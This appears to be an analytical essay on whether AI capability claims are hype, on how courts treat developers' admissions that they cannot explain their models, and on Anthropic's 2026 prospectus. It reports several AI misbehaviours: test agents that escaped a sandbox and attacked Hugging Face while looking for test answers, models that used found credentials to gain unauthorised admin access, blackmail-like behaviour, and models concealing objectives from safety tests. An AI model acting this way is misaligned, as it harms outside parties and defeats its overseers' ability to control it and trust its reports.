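Some security specialists thought the reaction to Mythos went further than the evidence supported. Insurance Journal quotes Isaac Evans, head of the software-security company Semgrep, who called the model "a real technical advance" but said the response went beyond what anyone knew about its effects in the field. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people should read whatever a company publishes alongside a new model as advertising to customers and investors. It criticises the podcast host Rob Wiblin for repeating Anthropic's claims about Mythos with little analysis of his own. In *Have Mythos' cyber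 capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin replied to similar criticism by saying he was "50/50" on the question.

In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates the skill of finding a flaw in a program from that of writing an exploit, an attack that uses the flaw. Anthropic had claimed both skills together.

Epoch AI was confident that Mythos was ahead of the trend on exploits. It combined about fifteen tests into one index and compared each model's score with the trend since early 2025. Mythos was about seven months ahead, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months, so on the old trend no model should have been as good until roughly November. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. Many people had thought the two models were level. According to Epoch AI, some had compared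 GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos, and others had relied on tests that were too easy to show a difference between the models.

A government evaluation, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, also calls Mythos a step up over earlier models, with a significant improvement on simulated attacks that take many steps. Mythos completed one of these attacks, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it.

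The evidence about finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 organisations that Epoch AI tracked, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) listed this spike as one sign that AI was finding flaws at scale. But the organisations were also spending far more on looking for flaws, partly with Anthropic's funding, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, tried Mythos, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos did better than the AI tools they had used before.

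Epoch AI takes the curl result as a sign that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. It could also mean that curl had hardly any flaws left, which would make it a poor test for telling an excellent model from a good one. Overall, Epoch AI judged that the abilities "aren't just 'hype'". Anthropic's claim about exploits held up well, but its claim about finding flaws remains unresolved.

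Evans may still have been right about the reaction, because a model can do well on tests without causing more successful attacks. In October, Stewart (2026) pointed in *The Epoch Brief* to new data in which cyber incidents had stayed flat since the release of Claude Fable 5, a later Anthropic model. Sceptics had made a similar point about GPT-5.5, whose launch led to no catastrophe. This kind of evidence is weaker than it looks, because a warning that makes organisations fix their software also prevents some of the attacks that would have confirmed it.

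### Boasts and ordinary work

AI's record looks less impressive when Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded models on tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects by the standards they expect of human colleagues. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, counted 11 tasks and summed up the result on automating Epoch as "not yet". The following month, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, and again none met the standard for an employee. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two newest, roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark scores, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower than Fable 5.2 on the real tasks.

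Greg Brockman remarked that Astra had reached artificial general intelligence. Given these results, anyone who took him to mean that it could do an ordinary research job as well as the people who hold such jobs would have overestimated it. This is the clearest case here of an executive claiming more than a later check supported, and the claim was a plain boast, not talk of mystery.

Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmark scores can also create false impressions. Researchers often design benchmarks to compare new models with old ones, not with people, and they prefer tasks that are easy to mark. Companies also sometimes train models specifically to score well on a benchmark. Accurate scores may therefore inflate people's estimates more than talk about black boxes does. Epoch's own test has limits too. It covers a small number of tasks at one demanding research organisation, and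 a model that falls short of an employee's standard can still save that employee time.

### Forecasts that were too low

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that most people had expected too little progress. If years of alarming talk had inflated expectations, they should have expected too much. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Todd had expected more progress than most, and critics had accused him of believing the chief executives' hype, yet his own forecasts for two well-known benchmarks were far too low.

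| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long people take | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

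AI's progress in mathematics surprised people most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI's solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who had predicted this, and Gary Marcus had called his prediction "pure fantasy".

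Company leaders were the only group that mostly expected progress too soon, as critics would predict. Todd reckons it would have been sensible to assume that anything they promised in six months would take six to 18. This was mild hype, and people who believed the leaders were still closer to the truth than people who ignored them altogether.

Revenue should not count in this argument, because hype that works would raise it too. The benchmark results are better evidence, though the Epoch tests show how far a benchmark can be from ordinary work. People can also overestimate today's chatbot, by trusting it with a legal question it will get wrong, while underestimating what next year's will do. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. So the forecasts don't rule out that some people overestimate AI, but they do count against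 the assumption that the public generally thinks AI is improving faster than it is. They also fit Tully and colleagues' finding that people who know less about AI think it less capable.

None of this shows that the warnings failed to raise expectations. Without them, people might have expected even less.

### When good marketing is not hype

A locksmith who truthfully warns a neighbourhood that burglars can open a common type of lock will sell more locks. The locksmith may have intended this, but the neighbours still end up with a more accurate idea of how secure their locks are.

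Suppose a model can do 70 tasks out of 100 and the public thinks it can do 40. A warning that raises the public's guess to 60 leaves people better informed, while one that raises it to 90 leaves them believing the model can do 20 tasks that it can't. Both warnings make the product more attractive, but only the second is hype. Either could bring the company new customers or a higher share price, so those gains don't show which kind of warning it gave. Somebody has to test the product to find out. Many accusations of criti-hype are weak because they rest only on the fact that a warning made AI sound powerful.

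The same warning can also inform one listener and mislead another. A bank might have concluded from the Mythos announcement that it would have less time to repair known flaws, and Epoch AI's evidence supports that. An official might have concluded that any criminal with such a model could immediately carry out attacks that had been out of reach, which several specialists dispute. Anthropic deserves some blame for the official's mistake if its wording encouraged it, but the warning would still have helped the bank.

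Admissions of ignorance are harder to check in this way, because they make no claim about what the model can do. Altman's post of 1 September 2026 paired a claim of great capability with an admission of ignorance, and outsiders could test only the claim. It was true of Astra on hacking, but only partly true on Epoch's tasks. The admission gives a careful listener a reason to be less certain about AI, but no reason to expect more of it. Neither Hoes and Gilardi nor Tully and colleagues tested whether people who hear that nobody understands AI come to expect more of it anyway.

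## Whether pleading ignorance reduces legal responsibility

In court, an admission of ignorance matters mainly as evidence of what the company knew. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack. The models tested included GPT‑5.6 Sol and a more capable model that it had not yet released, according to City & State Pennsylvania (2026). OpenAI meant to keep the test in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet, but the agents got out. The state says about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the test answers, and found that they had accessed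 five customer datasets. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack another company. Whether that reduces OpenAI's liability depends on which law applies. Under negligence law, a company is liable for harm that it should have foreseen and failed to take reasonable care to prevent. Under strict product liability, it is liable for harm caused by a defective product, however careful it was. Consumer-protection law prohibits misleading statements about a product, even if the product works.

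### What OpenAI could have foreseen

In 1951 a ship called the *Wagon Mound* spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. Welding at a nearby wharf set the oil alight, and the fire damaged the wharf and two other ships. The wharf's owners lost their claim in 1961 because, on the evidence in their case, the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that such oil would burn on water. The owners of the two ships sued separately and won in 1966. Their evidence showed that a competent engineer would have seen a small risk of fire, and the judges held that a reasonable person does not ignore a small risk of serious harm when it is easy to avoid.

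An admission of ignorance can help either side in a lawsuit. The developer can argue that no one could have predicted what its model did. The claimant can reply that the developer knew it could not predict the model and ran it anyway. The claimant's argument is usually stronger, just as the owner of a dog that has already bitten people can't escape blame by saying that nobody understands how a dog's mind works.

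Courts also tend to ask whether a company could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a 1963 British case, workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole in Edinburgh. A boy knocked one in, and an explosion burned him badly. The boy won because it was foreseeable that a child might burn himself on a lamp, even though the explosion was not. A developer's inability to trace an output through the weights therefore matters less than it seems. In a negligence case over Hugging Face, much would depend on how the judge described the harm. A developer would struggle to foresee hundreds of agents cooperating to break out of a sandbox and into one particular company, but could much more easily foresee that a model set to work on hacking, without its usual safeguards, would attack something outside the test.

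The developer may also not know how large the risk is. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand, deciding a case about a barge that had broken loose, suggested that a person is negligent if the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose a better sandbox would cost $5 million and an escape would do $1 billion of damage. If the chance of an escape is one in 1,000, the expected loss is $1 million and the sandbox is not worth buying. If the chance is one in ten, the expected loss is $100 million. A company that doesn't know which figure is right, and treats them as equally likely, should use the average of about 5%. The expected loss is then about $50 million, ten times the cost of the sandbox. Courts rarely make such calculations, but the example shows why not knowing the risk can be a reason to take more care.

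California accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance (interfering with rights that a whole community shares). Although the state did not sue for negligence, foreseeability is still central to its case. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction. It alleges that OpenAI knew its models "do not behave predictably" and would sometimes take destructive or deceptive steps to finish a task. OpenAI allegedly removed the models' safeguards during experiments and ran them in a testing environment with known kinds of weakness. The state also says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped.

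The state thus argues that the models' unpredictability made the attack foreseeable. The two are consistent, since someone who stores fireworks next to a stove can foresee a fire without knowing which one will go off first. The allegation about earlier escapes, which the state still has to prove, is potentially the most damaging. If agents had already got out, OpenAI could have expected that it might happen again without any theory of neural networks.

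OpenAI's own warnings could be used against it. When California cities and counties sued paint manufacturers for creating a public nuisance with lead paint, an appeal court held in 2017 that the plaintiffs had to prove the companies knew of the hazard when they promoted the paint for use inside homes. If a court applies a similar test to OpenAI, the state can point out that the company has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

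OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seems to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that since the attack, OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that act against its instructions.

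The fact that California sued only one company is a weak legal defence, though it is fair to ask why. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugs responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports. Few tugs had them at the time, but Hand said that a whole industry may be too slow to take a precaution. If the other labs had identified the problem before July, it is also harder to argue that OpenAI could not have foreseen it.

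The argument would help more if it showed that no lab knows how to contain such models, because the state would then have to explain what OpenAI should have done. The state might answer that OpenAI should not have run the test, or that it should have used the more isolated environments, tighter limits on internet access and extra monitoring it announced afterwards. California's rules of evidence generally stop a plaintiff from using precautions taken after an event to prove negligence, but the state could use other evidence that such precautions were available in July.

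### Defects that nobody could have discovered

Strict product liability mostly rules out ignorance as a defense, but there are exceptions. In California, a maker sued for failing to warn of a danger is liable only if the danger was known, or knowable by the best science of the time. American courts are also still deciding when software counts as a product.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settles that question for its member states by defining software, including AI systems, as a product. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, a date that the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected in May from 10 December. The old rules still cover products that went on sale before then, such as the version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI released in September, but a substantial later change, such as a major software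 update, can bring a product under the new rules.

The directive keeps the development-risk defence, which might seem well suited to AI companies. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, nobody could have discovered the defect when the product went on the market or while the manufacturer still controlled it.

This defence is much narrower than "we do not understand how it works". The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a company can't rely on having failed to look. The company must also show that nobody could have discovered the defect, not just that nobody could explain it. A developer can find out by testing that its chatbot recommends dangerous doses of a medicine, even if nobody can say which weights cause this. Because a developer usually controls a model through updates long after releasing it,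 it must also keep up with what researchers learn during that time.

The defence is harder to apply when a risk is well known but can't be detected in a particular product. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), the English High Court heard claims from 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood was infected, but for part of the period they had no test to identify it. The judge rejected the defence, holding that it protects makers from liability for unknown risks, not for known ones that they can't find in a given bag of blood. A Dutch court had decided the other way in a 1999 case about HIV. Under the English ruling, a developer that has publicly warned that its models may behave harmfully in ways it can't predict has described a known risk and will struggle to use the defence, though it might still succeed under the Dutch approach.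 Member states can also exclude the defence in some circumstances, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the old directive.

The directive also lets a court order a company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, once a claimant has produced enough facts to make the claim plausible. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets, but it can require the company to present technical material in a form people can understand. If the company fails to comply, the court will presume that its product was defective. A developer that can't explain its model's behavior still has test results, system prompts and records of earlier complaints to disclose.

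Claimants normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The directive relaxes this requirement when proof is excessively difficult, in particular because the product is technically or scientifically complex. If the claimant shows that the product was likely to be defective, or that a defect was likely to have caused the damage, the court must presume that point and the company must disprove it.

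Suppose a man follows a chatbot's advice on how much of a medicine to take and ends up in hospital. He can't show how the model arrived at the dose. But a court orders the company to disclose its own tests, which record similar mistakes, and doctors confirm that such a dose would cause his injury. The court could then presume that the chatbot was defective and that the defect harmed him. The company, rather than the man, would then need a good explanation of the model's behaviour, and saying that nobody has one would not help it.

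The directive would not help Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim under it, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of data that they do not use for work. It also mainly covers products that companies sell or supply. California describes the models that attacked Hugging Face as experimental versions, and a manufacturer is not liable for a product it never put on the market. The directive therefore largely excludes the most capable models inside the labs, which worry many of the people who work there.

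### When the statement is itself the wrong

Under American consumer law, a business deceives people if it is likely to mislead them about something that matters to their choices, even if it doesn't intend to. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer regulator, also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. A company can safely say "We do not know how our models work" under these rules, since it is true. But if it can't predict how a model will behave, it needs some other good reason for telling people that the model is under control.

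California makes this kind of accusation against OpenAI. It says the company assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but failed to follow its own policies and missed agents that had escaped. According to Xinhua, the state also says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If these figures are right, OpenAI had not told the public about more than 50 of them.

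The state wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it has sued. If the court treated each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total 80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. But a court may count misleading statements instead. In 2022 a California appeal court approved a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, based on the number of misleading communications. If a court found that OpenAI had misled a million Californians and counted each of them as a violation, the penalty could be as much as $2.5 billion for each entity. OpenAI could therefore face much larger penalties for its statements about its safeguards than for the incidents in which they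 failed.

A newer California law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage that risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must involve certain dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty can reach $1 million per violation.

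SB 53 exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. An honest admission of ignorance should therefore be safe, but a confident claim to have ruled out a danger is risky unless the company had good grounds for it. A company that invented a catastrophic danger to make its model sound powerful could also break the law, since it would be making a false statement about catastrophic risk. Such a violation would be very hard to prove, because an executive who sincerely holds a frightening opinion about the future could rely on the exemption.

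On 14 October 2026 eight other state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly accusing it of making unfounded safety claims, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. Most of the harms they describe involve ChatGPT's users, including dangerous medical advice and encouragement of suicide. But they also cite OpenAI's own admissions about the Hugging Face attack, and Iowa makes a separate claim about the company's testing of autonomous agents. The states also say that OpenAI falsely calls its product "trustworthy and reliable". That assurance contrasts with statements by the company's executives about how little they understand their models.

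The FTC has been investigating since the summer. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer-protection law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Curi (2026) writes in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that each company's demand runs to 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. With those documents, the agency can compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. It has not accused Anthropic or OpenAI of breaking the law.

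Candour is only a partial defence against the FTC, which can act against unfair practices as well as deceptive ones. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. A company that is honest about a dangerous product could still be acting unfairly, particularly if the product harms people who never chose to use it.

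Four nonprofit groups took this argument further on 12 November, when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. Their case relies largely on the developers' own statements. In Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the groups call the models "black boxes that Defendants do not fully understand" and argue that companies can't protect the public from systems they don't comprehend. They write that the companies "are not wrong" in their warnings of catastrophe, and do not accuse the executives of exaggerating.

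The groups use some of these quotations loosely. For example, they cite Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that is a prediction about consequences, not evidence of what OpenAI understands about its current models. Unlike the attorney general, the groups are also private plaintiffs, who under this California law must have lost money or property because of the practice they complain of and cannot rely on a general danger to humanity.

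### Companies that use systems they cannot explain

American lenders have faced this problem for longer than AI developers. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must be able to give the applicant specific reasons. In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator of consumer lending, said that this was true even of lenders that used complex algorithms (CFPB, 2022). *CFPB Circular 2022-03*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that the regulator had in mind models so opaque that even the lender could not accurately identify the reasons for a refusal. Such a lender could not excuse itself by blaming the model. It had to find a reliable way to explain its refusals or stop using the model to make them.

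The CFPB's list *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the regulator withdrew that guidance on 12 May 2025, along with many other documents. WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments* notes that some of them might return. But the guidance only interpreted the law, so withdrawing it did not repeal the duty to give reasons. The regulation under the Act still forbids lenders to simply tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) notes that states and private plaintiffs can still bring cases. A lender that blames its algorithm now probably has less to fear from the federal regulator, but its legal position is much the same.

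The duty covers only refusals and other unfavourable decisions. Affirm's chief executive said he "wouldn't know" why the company had made a particular loan. Because Affirm had accepted that customer, the rule didn't require him to explain the decision to them.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, had asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that a customer could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline did not in fact give the discount after travel, and it refused Moffatt's claim. Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and called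 it "a remarkable submission".

Rivers treated the case as negligent misrepresentation, which means causing loss by carelessly giving someone false information. He held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot, and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The correct rule was elsewhere on the site, but he saw no reason for a customer to check one part against another. He awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

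The decision is famous but has little formal weight, because the tribunal handles small claims and its rulings don't bind other courts. Air Canada presented no evidence about how the chatbot worked, so Rivers did not have to decide whether anyone could have predicted its mistake. He also did not consider whether the company that built the chatbot should share the blame. The case does show how weak the excuse sounds when a chatbot's answers are easy to check, since Air Canada knew its own refund policy and could have compared the answers with it.

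### Whether ignorance has worked as a shield

By early December 2026 no court had ruled on California's suit, and OpenAI had not publicly argued that the Hugging Face attack was unforeseeable. Its main public reply was that all the leading labs face the same problem. In the cases described here, plaintiffs have used the developers' admissions more than the developers have. They use them much as Kroll would wish, to ask why a company went ahead with a system it could not vouch for. Air Canada tried something close to a plea of ignorance and lost. Pleading ignorance has therefore not worked so far, although no court has ruled on that argument in a case about a leading developer's model.

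Ignorance of how models work may still protect companies by making it difficult to prove that a model caused harm. American claimants can't rely on the EU's presumptions. If a chatbot encourages a suicidal user, the family has to show that the chatbot contributed to the death, and the company can argue that the user's illness would have led to it anyway. Since nobody can fully trace why the model wrote what it did, both sides have to argue from transcripts, test results and expert opinion, and the company holds most of the test results. A family with little money may settle or never sue. A state has more power to demand evidence, but California says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If so, OpenAI's secrecy has obstructed the state's investigation more than ignorance of how the models work has.

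## What Anthropic told investors in its 2026 prospectus

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document that a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it first sells shares to the public. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus may have to compensate them, so its lawyers check the wording far more closely than they would for an essay. Prospectus readers mainly want to know whether they will make money. If talk of danger and mystery helps to sell AI to investors, as Serazio and Seymour argue, such talk should be prominent in Anthropic's prospectus.

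People were curious about the prospectus's wording well before they saw it. In September, after Coxon's resignation, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) called "we might cause the end of civilization" a "doozy of a risk factor" and asked how Anthropic's lawyers would handle it. The website The State of AI pointed out that existential risk had been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss" for five years. Now the company's officers and directors would have to sign its statements about that risk, and four of the world's largest banks would underwrite the sale.

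### How risk factors work

American rules require a company to describe the main risks of buying its shares, known as risk factors. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue if the filing misstated an important fact or was misleading because it left out a fact. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, but its directors, the officers who signed the filing and the banks that underwrote the offering can escape liability if they investigated with reasonable care.

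Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). If a false statement in the filing came to light and the shares were worth $50 when the buyers sued, they could claim up to $33 a share, or about $32 billion in total if every share in the offering qualified. Anthropic could reduce that amount by showing that part of the fall had other causes.

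Lawyers put in nearly every risk they can think of, because adding a warning costs a company almost nothing and leaving one out could cost it billions. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a long and wide-ranging list of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). In 2020 the SEC tried to discourage padding by requiring a short summary whenever the risk factors run past 15 pages.

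Shareholders who sue a company will struggle to argue that it hid a danger it had warned them about. A warning can also protect the company from liability for an optimistic forecast. In 1988 Donald Trump's companies sold $675 million of bonds to finish the Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City, telling buyers they believed it would earn enough to pay its debts. It didn't, and the bondholders sued. A federal appeal court upheld the dismissal of their case in 1993, because the prospectus had explained in detail why the casino might fail. Lawyers call this principle the "bespeaks caution" doctrine. The court said that the warnings must be "substantive and tailored" to the forecast.

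In 1995, Congress gave companies stronger protection from lawsuits over their forecasts, but it excluded initial public offerings. Anthropic therefore has to rely mainly on a doctrine developed by judges for its first sale of shares, and vague warnings provide little protection under that doctrine.

Neither protection covers a false statement about what has already happened. In its annual report for 2016, Facebook warned that outsiders might misuse its users' data. Shareholders later sued, alleging that the company already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had done so. In 2023 a federal appeals court let the suit proceed because a company can mislead people by presenting a past event as a mere possibility. The Supreme Court took up Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it in 2024 without deciding the question.

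Statements of opinion are harder to challenge in court than statements of fact. In a 2015 case about Omnicare, a company that supplied medicines to nursing homes, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a prospectus isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong, though it can still mislead if the company left out facts that undercut it. Anthropic may therefore tell investors that it believes its safeguards work, but not if it withholds tests that suggest they don't.

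### What Anthropic wrote about understanding and control

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic says its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. In its most direct admission of ignorance, the company says its ability to measure how well aligned the models are "may decline as a result".

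The rate of misbehaviour that testers record is the true rate multiplied by the share of cases they catch. If a model misbehaves in 5% of tasks and testers catch 80% of those cases, they record 4%. If they record 1% for the next model, its true rate may have dropped to 1.25%, with testers still catching 80% of cases. Or it may still misbehave in 5% of tasks but hide it so well that testers catch only a fifth of the cases. Admitting this is a larger concession than Amodei's 2025 sentence about how models work, because it concerns behaviour, which Altman had called extremely well characterised.

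Anthropic also told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, "including our safety research". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a review by Claude of the company's own risk assessment. A misaligned model could undermine such work or introduce weaknesses into the training of its successors. Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, quotes a passage about flaws "compounding across successive versions of Claude models" in ways that may be hard to detect. Carpenter also quotes the company's warning that it may notice a significant acceleration in its own development only after the fact. Amodei writes in his essays that nobody can follow what happens inside a model, and with this warning Anthropic adds that it may also lose track of its own progress.

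Anthropic also warns that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be able to cover a catastrophe. Insurers can pay for house fires because few houses burn at once, but a flaw in a widely used model could harm customers everywhere on the same day. David Sacks prefers product liability, but if Anthropic is right, insurers couldn't make up the shortfall when damages exceeded the company's assets.

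The prospectus reports some incidents that have already happened, and *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) lists several. Four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. One of them used a password it had discovered to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed system settings and read somebody's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. It also disclosed that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail. These disclosures are frank, but after the Facebook case a careful lawyer would have insisted on them regardless of the executives' views on candour.

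### Length and candour

The risk factors fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, by the Associated Press's count (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Mills gives the length as 69,800 words, the most in a comparison of selected technology companies, ahead of 50,400 for the quantum-computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta.

Mills calls the filing "an unusually candid warning", while Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) calls the disclosures "unusually exhaustive". "Exhaustive" is the safer description, because many of the 93 pages concern matters such as the dispute with the Pentagon, the founders' control of the company, local opposition to data centres and the risk of paying for more computing power than customers need. Long disclosures also don't necessarily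 reflect an existential risk. Quantinuum wrote more than three times as much as Meta, though no one expects its product to end humanity.

The comparison with SpaceX is more useful, because SpaceX also develops AI models and went public under the same law a few months earlier. Its risk factors took up 38 of more than 250 pages, according to Ortutay. Fear of lawsuits alone therefore doesn't explain the length of Anthropic's list, though page counts don't measure how frank each company was about its models. OpenAI can't be compared because it filed a confidential draft in June 2026, which stays private unless the company goes ahead with a sale.

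The better evidence of candour is in specific admissions that would worry a business customer. Anthropic could have satisfied a securities lawyer by writing only that its safety methods might fail, but it added that this could happen because models are learning to conceal things. That makes every reassuring test result from Anthropic a little less reassuring. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), the company also conceded that its safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour "are incomplete" and that people or models have already circumvented them.

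### Warnings without promises

Anthropic warned that its models' capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. This warning is a risk factor, which describes what might go wrong but doesn't commit the company to do anything about it. If that happened and Anthropic carried on regardless, shareholders would have little basis for complaining that they weren't told.

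Investors who read the warnings and want Anthropic to slow down can't easily force it to. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects a majority of the board. Investors would have to persuade those people. The trust is meant to balance profit against the public interest, so the arrangement could also protect a cautious decision from shareholders who wanted more speed.

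In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026), a dean at Tufts University, also complains that job losses and rogue agents appear in the filing only as possible costs to Anthropic. The company mentions people's overreliance on AI once, in passing, and does not mention the loss of skills that can follow. Chakravorti wants Anthropic to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about the harms to everyone else. The request is reasonable because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh the interests of people its conduct affects. But a prospectus is meant to inform buyers of shares, so it is a poor place to look for such an account. Some of Chakravorti's examples of missing harms, such as a Dutch fraud algorithm that wrongly flagged people, also have no obvious connection with Anthropic.

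Chakravorti notes, however, that Anthropic lists its own candour among the risks, telling investors that its public statements about AI's dangers "may be used against us in litigation". By the time trading began in November, four nonprofit groups had already used such statements in their suit against Anthropic and other developers.

### Why soften the danger for buyers of shares?

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic is "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He thinks the company wants to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible.

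The wording mostly supports him. The key sentence, which ABC News prints, begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" and takes another two dozen words to reach its conclusion, that advanced AI could threaten humanity if people build and run it without "appropriate safeguards". That condition is less reassuring because Anthropic calls its present safeguards incomplete. Amodei is much blunter elsewhere. Nolan cites his estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity, and Ortutay cites his September warning about swarms of AI agents.

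| Subject | Amodei outside the filing | Anthropic in the filing |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | A probability of 10% to 25% | "Concerns have been raised"; no probability |
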